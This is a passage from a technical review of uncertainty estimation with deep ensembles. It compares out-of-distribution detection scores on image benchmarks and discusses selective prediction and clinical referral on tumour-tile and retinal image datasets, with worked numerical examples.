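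They explain the failure by examining both parts of total uncertainty, average member entropy and disagreement. The members were individually much less confident on OOD images than on familiar ones, and members that are all unsure have little room to disagree. Suppose that, for an unfamiliar image and two classes, half the members predict (0.6, 0.4) and half predict (0.4, 0.6). The average member entropy is 0.673 nats and the disagreement score is 0.020. For a familiar image of moderate difficulty, half the members might predict (0.95, 0.05) and half (0.7, 0.3). The average entropy is then only 0.405, but the disagreement score is 0.059. Ranking by average entropy correctly puts the unfamiliar image first, but ranking by disagreement puts it second.

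Disagreement could still help as a supplement if OOD images had more of it than familiar images with the same average entropy. Xia and Bouganis found slightly more for textures, but not for the other OOD sets they plotted. Disagreement also varied much less between images than average entropy did, so total uncertainty mostly followed average entropy, which is why the two scores have nearly the same results in the table.

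The exception was ImageNet-O, where the disagreement score did best. This set consists of images chosen because a trained residual network confidently misclassified them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were also more confident on these images, which left them more room to disagree. Choosing images this way also puts any score based on confidence at a disadvantage. Disagreement also beat the entropy of the averaged prediction on ImageNet-O in the experiments with the credal wrapper.

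Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, had already found similar patterns of disagreement among images with the same average entropy. They argue that diversity contributes little to OOD detection and that a single larger network can match an ensemble's benefits. Xia and Bouganis instead conclude from the similar patterns that the differences between members do help, but not because disagreement is a sign of unfamiliarity.

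### An ensemble as several detectors

On their account, each network is a detector that makes its own mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Suppose that two networks give the following entropies to two familiar and two unfamiliar images:

| | Familiar 1 | Familiar 2 | Unfamiliar 1 | Unfamiliar 2 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 75% |
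| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |

Each network wrongly ranks one familiar image above one unfamiliar image, but they do this on different pairs, so their average ranks every pair correctly. The difference between the two networks is 0.4 on every image, so it cannot distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

Xia and Bouganis also prove that if one converts each member's score into a probability that the input is OOD, the average of these probabilities has a log loss no higher than the members have on average. The proof applies to any score, but it compares the ensemble with its average member rather than its best one, and it does not guarantee a better AUROC. It led to the prediction that averaging a better score should give a better ensemble. Averaged energy did have the best overall results, with a mean FPR at 95 of 43.4%. But the choice of score mattered more than the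 number of networks, since the energy of a single network beat the entropy of all five.

If the benefit comes from combining detectors that make different errors, the detectors don't need to be separate networks. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several scores with methods that truncate a network's features, and reports better results than existing methods that work on an already trained network. But combining scores doesn't always help. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a confidence score to a score based on distances between features. The sum detected textures better for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other ImageNet classes.

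### Detectors that need only one network

The simplest detector is *maximum softmax probability*, which flags inputs for which the highest class probability is low. It uses only the probabilities, so it ignores the overall size of the outputs. For example, outputs of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Energy* keeps this information:

energy = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

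Here zₖ is the output for class k before the softmax. The energies in the example are −2.41 and −7.41, so an energy detector treats the input with the smaller outputs as more likely to be OOD. This works to the extent that familiar inputs produce larger outputs.

Other detectors measure distance in *feature space*. The layer before the outputs represents each input as a list of numbers, called features, and an unfamiliar input may have features unlike those of any training example. The Mahalanobis method computes the mean of the training features for each class and a single estimate of their spread for all classes. It then measures an input's distance to the nearest class mean, scaling deviations by the spread in each direction. For example, if a class has mean (0, 0) and the features are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 3 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, then the point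 (3, 0) is at distance 1 and (0, 3) is at distance 6.

The *k-nearest-neighbours* method (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales all feature lists to the same length and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest training example, where k might be 50. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 would get a low score if the training set contained many similar digits, however uncertain its label. Disagreement is also supposed to avoid mistaking ambiguous inputs for unfamiliar ones, as total uncertainty can, but KNN does this without an ensemble.

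### Ensembles and single networks on a common benchmark

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared a deep ensemble with these detectors using the same datasets and training settings. It divided the OOD images into *near* sets, which contain objects similar to those in the training data, and *far* sets, such as digits, textures and scenes. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
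|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 89.6% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
| Energy | 87.4% | 88.9% | 71.3% | 68.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% | 70.1% |
| KNN | 90.5% | 92.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.6% | 93.2% | 82.7% | 80.7% |

The ensemble did about as well as KNN on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it had the highest AUROC of all the methods tested on near images, but KNN beat it on the other group. The ensemble was also the most accurate classifier on CIFAR-100, at 80.5% versus 77.1% for the single network, so better classification may explain some of its advantage. The table has only one row for the ensemble, so it cannot show whether disagreement contributed anything.

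Yang and colleagues ran each method only once and list this as a weakness. Later results suggest they were right to do so. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, used nearly the same near sets and averaged three training runs. Energy's score rose from 71.3% to 80.9% on CIFAR-100, and the Mahalanobis method's rose from 66.5% to 84.2% on CIFAR-10. KNN's score hardly changed on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%. The main v1.5 results do not include a deep ensemble.

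Distances in feature space remain competitive in more recent work. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) follows the OpenOOD procedure for CIFAR-10, using fixed features from a single network. KNN had a higher AUROC than the study's ensembles, but these varied only the last layer, so their members could differ less than those of a deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg found that some single networks designed to preserve distances between inputs were in the top tier for OOD detection and needed much less computation than a deep ensemble.

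### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues object to using any measure of a classifier's uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. Such measures reflect how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, rather than whether the input came from a different source than the training data. A classifier can be confident about an OOD input and uncertain about one from the same source as its training data.

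An unfamiliar input can produce no disagreement. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own three classes, but the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The task had not required the network to learn the difference between a cat and a dog. Adding ensemble members would not necessarily help, because each would be trained on the same task. If they all gave a dog a 99% probability of being a cat, the disagreement score would be zero. The ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues came close to this when its members, trained on digits, agreed most about the letter I.

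A familiar input can also produce high disagreement. Jordan's training runs, for example, disagreed on some ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Rare examples may cause such disagreement. If a training set of cats and dogs contains very few hairless cats, networks trained from different seeds may disagree about a new one. High epistemic uncertainty would be correct here, because the networks have not learned enough about such cats, but a benchmark would count it as a false alarm. So even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty might not reach an AUROC of 100%.

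Li and colleagues also found that ImageNet classifiers were unsure how to label photographs containing several kinds of object. When the researchers tried to distinguish these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 60%. This is stronger evidence against using total uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs than against using disagreement, because ensemble members could agree that several labels fit.

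#### Does more data make epistemic scores worse?

Li and colleagues also argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior would narrow to a single set of parameters and epistemic uncertainty would disappear, so epistemic scores could no longer detect OOD inputs. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian last layer on features from an ImageNet network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a layer with no parameter uncertainty. They plotted the confidence of the averaged prediction, not the disagreement score.

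This argument assumes that enough familiar data would also determine the predictions for unfamiliar inputs. That is more plausible for a last layer on fixed features, because it has relatively few parameters. But in Young's two-region example, no amount of training data lowers the mutual information in the unseen region. Zhang and colleagues also consider unseen regions, defining an OOD source as one that puts most of its probability where the training source puts almost none. Results from real networks are mixed, as Kendall and Gal found for unfamiliar scenes. Li and colleagues therefore show that more data can make epistemic scores worse at detection, but not that it must.

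#### Why no score is best for every OOD set

Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs would not be enough for the best possible detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that flags the least likely numbers under the familiar distribution ranks them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating higher numbers as more likely to be OOD gives 92.1%, because very negative numbers are rare among familiar inputs but even rarer among OOD inputs. If the OOD mean were −2, however, the same ranking would give only 7.9%. The best detector therefore depends on the distribution of OOD inputs, which cannot be learned from familiar data alone.

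One solution, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to give every class the same probability on examples of OOD inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC on near images to 88.3%, compared with about 81% for the best method without such examples. On far images it reached 81.4%, below KNN's 82.4%. The training examples were ImageNet photographs, which resemble the near images much more than they resemble digits or textures.

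### What can be said for the test

The usual defence of the OOD test is practical. Wang and colleagues treat better OOD detection as a sign of more informative uncertainty, without claiming that the two are identical. On this view, the test can be useful even if every ensemble member classifies a particular dog as a cat, because a good epistemic estimate only has to be higher for OOD inputs *on average*. Comparing two scores on the same images also removes some of the difficulties, since hairless cats and ambiguous labels affect both scores.

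This is a reasonable defence of using the test to reject very poor scores, but applying the test to Xia and Bouganis's results has an awkward consequence. They found that average member entropy, the standard estimate of *aleatoric* uncertainty, detected OOD inputs better than disagreement did on the same networks and images. If better detection means a better epistemic estimate, the standard labels for the two terms are reversed for these networks. Otherwise, detecting OOD inputs well is not good evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis do not choose between these interpretations, because they deliberately leave the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty out of their paper.

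Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two terms rise and fall together on ImageNet, which makes the second interpretation more plausible. When two scores are that closely related, a high AUROC for one of them is weak evidence of which kind of uncertainty is responsible.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

The defence also requires methods to rank similarly from one test to another, and often they don't. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on all their benchmarks. Among methods for an already trained network, KNN was best on near images for CIFAR-10, but on near images for ImageNet its AUROC was 71.1%, below the 76.0% of maximum softmax probability. ASH, which removes the smaller values in a late layer before computing a score, was the best of these methods on near images for ImageNet, at 78.2%, but reached only 75.3% on those for CIFAR-10, where maximum softmax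 probability reached 88.0%.

A new set of images can also reverse the result on ImageNet. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set. Among 21 detectors, those that reshape a network's activations or weights, as ASH does, were the weakest group. A method from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. No combination of detector and network had an FPR at 95 below 64.4%. The network that did best on other OOD sets averaged 21.2% on them but 65.0% on this one.

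Even with the same networks, which score works better also depends on whether the OOD images are near or far from the training data. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, energy had a higher average AUROC than entropy for a single network. But on ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, energy reached 76.0% and entropy 78.2%. Averaging over the ensemble raised both scores but did not change their order.

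Researchers also disagree about which inputs a detector should flag. Wang and colleagues count blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images as OOD, so flagging them raises CreDRO's score. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, and one version of their benchmark counts corrupted images as familiar, so flagging them lowers a detector's score.

How a network is trained also affects detection. On near images for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues raised the AUROC of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2% by training the network with AugMix, which alters the training images. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.6%. But outlier exposure improved detection on near images while slightly reducing accuracy. To isolate the effect of training, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 networks that share an architecture and training dataset and differ only in how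 they were trained. Comparisons between ensembles need the same control, as the unexplained accuracy of CreDRO's ordinary member showed.

Whether an ensemble appears to help can depend on the baseline. In Xia and Bouganis's results, the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction had a mean FPR at 95 of 58.0%. That is nearly 9 points better than a single network's maximum softmax probability, but 10 points worse than a single network's energy.

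This is a particular problem for the evidence on credal sets. The main CIFAR-10 comparison in the CreDRO paper covers eight methods but scores them all by either disagreement or the entropy gap, so it can show which epistemic score detects OOD images best, but not whether any of them beats entropy, energy or KNN. Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 90.6% from KNN on one network of the same type, averaged over CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' 20 ordinary networks reached the same AUROC on CIFAR-100 using disagreement, and CreDRO scored about two points higher. These figures don't establish which score detects better, because the two studies used different training and partly different OOD images, and the single network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary ensemble members. Computing KNN and averaged energy for the same 20 networks would show how much of the detection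 depends on disagreement.

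## Selective prediction and data from new hospitals

OOD benchmarks test whether a score separates two datasets. Selective prediction is closer to what a hospital needs, because it tests whether the inputs with the highest scores are the ones the classifier gets wrong. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), work on medical ensembles typically reports accuracy and sometimes calibration, but rarely what would happen if the classifier could refer cases to a person.

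### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and declining to answer costs c for every input. A classifier that knows the true label probabilities should answer with the most probable class, if it answers at all. The expected cost of answering is then 1 minus the probability of that class, so the classifier should decline when

1 − maxₖ pₖ > c

This is *Chow's rule*. If declining costs 0.1, the classifier should decline whenever its top probability is below 0.9.

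If the true probabilities θ are unknown, the probability that answering with class k is wrong is the average of 1 − θₖ over the plausible values of θ. That average is 1 − p̄ₖ, so the same rule applies to the averaged prediction. A guess about a fair coin has the same one-half chance of being wrong as a guess about a bent coin that has never been tossed, so the classifier should treat them alike. The decision depends on total uncertainty, not on how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

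The top probability and the entropy of the averaged prediction rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are more. For example, the prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) has lower entropy than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), at 0.693 nats compared with 0.950, but Chow's rule declines it first because its top probability is lower.

Ranking inputs by disagreement can make selective prediction less accurate than rejecting nothing. Suppose that every ensemble member gives (0.5, 0.5) for 50 inputs. For another 50, half the members give the first class 0.99 and half give it 0.81, an average of 0.90. If the averaged probabilities match the actual class frequencies, the classifier gets 50% of the first group and 90% of the second group right, or 70% overall. The disagreement scores are 0 and 0.054 nats, so a hospital that rejected the half of the inputs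 with the highest disagreement would discard the second group, and accuracy on the rest would be 50%. Rejecting the half with the highest total uncertainty would discard the first group instead and raise accuracy to 90%.

This helps to explain why aleatoric scores beat epistemic ones in González-García and colleagues' selective-prediction tests.

### When disagreement can help

The argument for using total uncertainty assumes that the ensemble's averaged probabilities are correct. They can be wrong on data from a new scanner, and disagreement between the ensemble's members might then show which ones to distrust.

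Suppose an ensemble gives an average tumour probability of 0.9 to each of 200 image tiles from a new scanner. On 100 of them, every member gives 0.9, and 90 contain tumour. On the other 100, half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.81, and only 70 contain tumour. Total uncertainty is the same for all 200 tiles, so it can't separate the two groups. Declining to classify the tiles on which the members disagree raises accuracy from 80% to 90%.

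Disagreement helps in this example because it predicts errors that the averaged probability does not. Whether it does so after a real shift has to be tested, and it can't do so where all the members make the same mistake. Even where disagreement helps, there is no reason to discard the averaged prediction. One could use disagreement to correct it, as JUCAL does, and then apply Chow's rule to the result, although a hospital may not have the labelled data from its new scanner that this correction requires.

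There is also a reason to care about epistemic uncertainty that has nothing to do with shift. Chow's rule charges the same cost for every referral, as if an expert were equally useful on every case. Suppose instead that a pathologist knows the true label probabilities for each image but can't see anything that would resolve the remaining ambiguity. Referring a coin toss to this pathologist only replaces one guess with another. Referral improves accuracy only if the pathologist would choose a different class. Treating the members as equally plausible versions of the truth, the expected improvement is

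(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘₖ − maxₖ p̄ₖ

If every member gives (0.5, 0.5), this score is zero. If half the members give (0.99, 0.01) and half give (0.01, 0.99), it is 0.49. It is also zero when some members give (0.99, 0.01) and the rest give (0.81, 0.19), because the same class has the highest probability in every member's prediction. This is also an epistemic score, derived from the same loss-based construction as the entropy and variance decompositions, with the error rate as the loss.

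A real pathologist may resolve an image that is ambiguous on its own by ordering another stain or reading the patient's history. The right score for referral therefore depends partly on what information the expert can add. Total uncertainty is the better guide if the expert can usually determine the label, and an epistemic score is better if the expert faces the same ambiguity as the classifier.

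### Measuring rejection

The *accuracy–rejection curve* plots accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share of inputs rejected. It contains the same information as the risk–coverage curve. If the score is useful, accuracy should rise as the classifier rejects more inputs.

Researchers usually compare methods by the area under this curve. In the earlier example with five in-distribution inputs, the accuracies after rejecting zero to four inputs are 60%, 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%. Their average, 80.3%, is a simple approximation to the area.

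This number mixes two things, how accurate the classifier is and how well the score ranks its errors. Let e be the error rate with no rejection. A score that ranks inputs at random has an expected area of 1 − e, while a perfect score, which rejects every error first, has an area of

(1 − e)(1 − log(1 − e))

For a classifier with 95% accuracy, the area is therefore 95% with a useless score and 99.9% with a perfect one. This leaves little room to distinguish methods on easy datasets. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the deep ensemble's area was 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. Most of this difference could come from ImageNet being harder to classify.

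Wang and colleagues, who cite Jaeger and colleagues (2023) for the use of the area, also report a normalised curve. If A(r) is the accuracy after rejecting a share r of the inputs, they plot

(A(r) − A(0)) / (100% − A(0))

This is the fraction of the possible improvement in accuracy that rejection has achieved. It starts at 0, reaches 1 when no errors remain, and becomes negative if rejection lowers accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 75% gives a value of 0.375, as does raising it from 92% to 95%.

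Normalising does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. A classifier that makes more errors has to reject more inputs to eliminate them all, even if its score ranks them perfectly. The highest possible area under the normalised curve is 97.5% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 89.3% for one with 80% accuracy. The more accurate classifier can therefore have the larger normalised area without ranking its errors any better.

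The area also gives a lot of weight to errors the classifier makes with high confidence. Suppose it misclassifies one of five inputs. The average accuracy is 96% if that input is rejected first, 91% if second, 74% if fourth and 54% if last. Moving the error from fourth to last lowers the average by 20 points because accuracy on the single remaining input falls from 100% to 0%. The effect is less extreme in large test sets, but the area still depends heavily on accuracy at rejection rates that few hospitals would accept.

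One way to avoid this is to count accepted errors as a share of all inputs rather than of the inputs that remain. In the five-input example, moving the error back by one place then always raises the average by 4 points. A hospital can use this measure to estimate how many patients will get a wrong automatic answer, and the ordinary curve to judge how far to trust each answer.

The choice of measure can change which method looks best. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* cites Pugnana and Ruggieri's observation that methods that succeed on error rate can fail on a ranking metric.

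### Tumour detection with two new scanners

Wang and colleagues tested CreDRO on Camelyon17, a set of 50 digitised slides of breast lymph node tissue from five medical centres in the Netherlands. The slides are marked with outlines of where cancer has spread, and the task is to decide whether a small tile cut from a slide contains tumour. The setup follows a benchmark of uncertainty methods on tissue images by Mehrtens and colleagues (2023).

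| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres | 0, 1 and 3 | 0, 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Scanner maker | 3DHistech | 3DHistech | Philips (2), Hamamatsu (4) |
| Tiles | 383,406 | 110,561 | 255,968 |

Every test tile therefore comes from a centre and a scanner absent from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary ensembles, CreDRO and credal deep ensembles, each with five members, and repeated the experiment five times. They scored the credal sets by the width of the tumour-probability interval instead of the entropy gap.

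CreDRO had the largest area under the accuracy–rejection curve and also did best on the normalised curves. Its intervals were noticeably wider on tiles it misclassified than on tiles it classified correctly. The credal deep ensembles became less accurate as they rejected more tiles, so the tiles with the lowest estimated uncertainty contained more errors than average. The ensembles' intervals were narrow overall and barely differed in width between correct and incorrect predictions.

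This failure would have been hard to predict from the OOD benchmarks. In the same paper, five-member credal deep ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 had a higher AUROC than ordinary ensembles on all five OOD datasets, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The two tests use different networks and different scores, so they don't show why the results differ. But a method that separates CIFAR-10 from pictures of clothing well can evidently still rank its errors in the wrong order on new medical images.

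In this test, the score has to identify the new tiles that the classifier gets wrong. Flagging every unfamiliar input is a perfect result on an OOD benchmark, but here all the tiles are unfamiliar, so flagging them all would leave no predictions. A case study in Wang and colleagues' earlier paper on distilling an ensemble into one network used the same division of centres and called centres 2 and 4 the OOD set. Under that description, the detector should block a Philips tile even when the classifier gets it right, whereas selective prediction counts that correct answer as a success.

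#### What the comparison leaves out

Wang and colleagues rejected tiles only by epistemic scores. They did not report a curve for the same ensembles' total uncertainty, which Chow's rule recommends when the averaged probabilities are reliable. Adding that curve would need no further training, since the averaged predictions are already available. Without it, the result shows that CreDRO's intervals rank errors better than two other epistemic scores do, but not that a hospital should prefer them to the averaged tumour probability.

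The two scores also overlap. If the interval has width w and there are M members, the averaged prediction must give the less likely class a probability of at least w/M. With five members and an interval of width 0.5, for example, the averaged prediction can't be more than 90% confident. A wide interval therefore always implies some total uncertainty, which may explain part of CreDRO's success. But a narrow interval can occur at any level of total uncertainty. If all the members give 0.5, for instance, the interval has zero width and total uncertainty is at its maximum.

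The medical test also omits the two controls that separated the effect of CreDRO's training from that of its score in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The ordinary ensemble differs from CreDRO in both training and score, assuming Wang and colleagues scored it by disagreement as they did elsewhere, so the test can't show whether training the members for different degrees of shift caused the improvement. Scoring the ordinary ensemble by interval width too would be a simple check.

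The 255,968 test tiles provide less evidence than that many independent samples would, because they come from only two centres, and tiles from one slide share the same tissue, stain and scanner. Repeating the training five times shows how much the result depends on the random seed, but not how much it would vary between hospitals. Each test centre also has its own scanner, so the test can't separate the effect of the scanner from differences in how the centres prepare slides.

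If one curve combines tiles from two centres, a score could perform well by separating the scanners, without identifying individual errors. Suppose that a classifier is 95% accurate at one centre and 80% accurate at the other, with the same number of tiles from each. Rejecting every tile from the second centre would raise accuracy from 87.5% to 95%. A separate curve for each centre would show whether the score also distinguishes correct from incorrect predictions within a centre.

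### When some errors are worse than others

Accuracy treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, propose deferring patients according to the classes that the uncertainty involves. They split the disagreement score approximately into one term per class:

Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2p̄ₖ)

Here Var(pₖ) is the variance of class k's probability across the sampled networks. The sum of these terms is close to the disagreement score, and on 7,948 test images the two had a rank correlation of 0.998.

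Dividing by p̄ₖ gives more weight to disagreement about improbable classes. Suppose half the networks give a severe disease a probability of 0.02 and half give it 0.10. The variance is 0.0016 and the term is 0.0133. If they instead gave it 0.46 and 0.54, the variance would be the same but the term would be only 0.0016. Plain variance can therefore miss doubt about a rare but dangerous disease, because the variance is always small when the average probability is small.

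Toure and Stephens tested this on 39,970 photographs of the retina from three public collections. The classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, on a four-grade scale whose top two grades are critical and require treatment. They used a Bayesian network, drew 30 sets of weights from an approximate posterior, and measured how often the classifier gave critical patients a safe grade. The table gives this miss rate among the critical patients the classifier did not defer.

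| Score used for deferral | Average over all deferral rates | With 20% of patients deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 60.4% | 40.1% |
| 1 minus the top probability | 63.9% | 43.9% |
| Disagreement score | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| Variance of the critical grades | 65.0% | 40.9% |
| Largest Cₖ among the critical grades | 28.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement did much better than total uncertainty. This is consistent with Chow's rule, because the rule in its simple form assigns the same loss to every error, while this test counts only one kind of error. Suppose missing a critical patient incurs a loss L and other errors incur negligible loss. If the classifier is about to give a safe grade and its averaged probability of a critical grade is q, the expected loss is Lq, and the classifier should defer when Lq > c, where c is the loss from deferring.

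With L = 10 and c = 0.5, the classifier should defer whenever q exceeds 5%. An averaged prediction of (0.90, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02) for the four grades has q = 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the patient should see a doctor. For (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01), q is only 0.02, so the classifier can answer even though the entropy is higher. None of the ten deferral scores in the experiment ranks patients by q. The results show that entropy is a poor basis for deferral when some errors are much worse than others, but not that doing better requires an epistemic score.

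The miss rate also leaves deferred patients out of its denominator, so it can rise even when no more patients are missed. Suppose a classifier misses 30 of 100 critical patients. If it defers 20 of the 70 it would have graded correctly, the miss rate rises from 30% to 37.5% (30 of 80), although the number of missed patients is unchanged and 20 more have been sent to a doctor. Scores that defer many correctly recognised critical patients therefore look worse on this measure than they would in a count of all patients harmed.

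The ranking of the scores changed with the way Toure and Stephens sampled the networks. They also tested a score called CBEC, which measures how much probability shifts between safe and critical grades from one network to another. For each pair of a safe and a critical grade, it multiplies the square root of CᵢCⱼ by the strength of the negative correlation between their probabilities, then sums the results. Pairs with a positive correlation contribute nothing. If Cᵢ is 0.01, Cⱼ is 0.04 and the correlation is −0.9, the pair contributes 0.018.

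With the Bayesian network, CBEC's miss rate averaged 41.6%, much higher than the best score's. With networks sampled by randomly switching off units, CBEC had the lowest miss rate, at 19.7%, compared with 41.9% for the largest critical Cₖ. CBEC was also best with an ordinary five-member ensemble, at 22.3% compared with 39.0%. Toure and Stephens conclude that the posterior approximation affects the result at least as much as the choice of score. A hospital would therefore have to choose its deferral score using the networks it plans to deploy, then check that choice on different patients.

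Toure and Stephens pooled the three collections and then divided them by patient. The training and test sets therefore contain photographs from the same sources, so this experiment is also not a test on new hospitals. Even so, with the best score in the table, 30% of the remaining critical patients still had a safe grade after a fifth of all patients had been deferred.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs together

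A deployed classifier meets both ambiguous familiar cases and inputs that it should not be judging at all, and it has one decision to make about each. Chow's rule extends to this situation. Let u be the probability that an input is OOD, and let β be the cost of answering on an OOD input. The classifier should decline when

uβ + (1 − u)(1 − maxₖ pₖ) > c

Here pₖ is the probability of class k if the input is familiar. Suppose β is 1 and c is 0.1. For an input with a top probability of 0.95 and a 2% chance of being OOD, the expected loss from answering is 0.069. This is below c, so the classifier should answer. If the chance of being OOD is 10%, the expected loss rises to 0.145 and the classifier should decline. It should also decline an input that is certainly familiar but has a top probability of 0.5.

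The rule requires two quantities, and a single score would supply both only by chance. It also requires an estimate of u, which depends on how common OOD inputs are and what they look like. Li and colleagues' argument that familiar data alone can't determine the best OOD detector therefore applies here too.

Toure and Stephens's results illustrate that the two quantities can require different scores. They trained a network to predict death among intensive-care patients from 44 measurements and used newborns as the OOD group. Summing Cₖ over both outcomes detected the newborns with an AUROC of 81.5%, while the death term alone gave 74.0%. Focusing on the critical classes had helped with deferral in the retina test, but here most of the signal was in the survival term.

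The disagreement score reached 80.2% on the newborns, compared with 68.8% for maximum softmax probability. Xia and Bouganis found the opposite on photographs, where the uncertainty of one network worked better than disagreement among five. But the newborn test used sampled Bayesian networks, and the disagreement score was lower with a deep ensemble, at 75.2%.

### From a rejection curve to clinical use

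Data from new hospitals contain the kinds of change in scanners, staining and patients that a classifier will meet in practice. They also have labels, so researchers can check whether a score finds errors, not only whether it recognises a new source. But an accuracy–rejection curve drawn from stored images assumes conditions that a hospital does not have.

The curve doesn't show which threshold to use. To draw it, researchers sort all the test tiles by score and remove a chosen share, so they always get the rejection rate they chose. A working system has to fix its threshold before it sees the new tiles. Suppose that rejecting tiles with intervals wider than 0.2 removes 10% of tiles at the original centres. If a new scanner makes all the intervals wider, the same threshold might remove 60%. The curve would be the same in either case. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method for choosing a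 threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate, but the guarantee requires labelled examples from the same source as the new data.

The accuracy–rejection curve also doesn't show what happens to the rejected cases. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate overall and 92% accurate on the 80% of cases it keeps. It would have been right on 57% of the remaining cases, which it refers to doctors. If doctors are right on 80% of those, the accuracy of the whole system rises to 89.6%. If the referred cases are so difficult that doctors are right on only 55%, it falls slightly, to 84.6%. The curve is the same in both situations. To find out which one applies, doctors need to read the referred cases, preferably in ordinary working conditions, since knowing that the classifier has declined a case might change how they read it.

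Finally, high accuracy over tiles doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis for the patient. A slide with one small metastasis may produce thousands of tumour-free tiles and only a few that contain tumour. A classifier can miss those few and still have excellent accuracy over all the tiles. Using an uncertainty score to reject them helps only if someone then looks at the slide.
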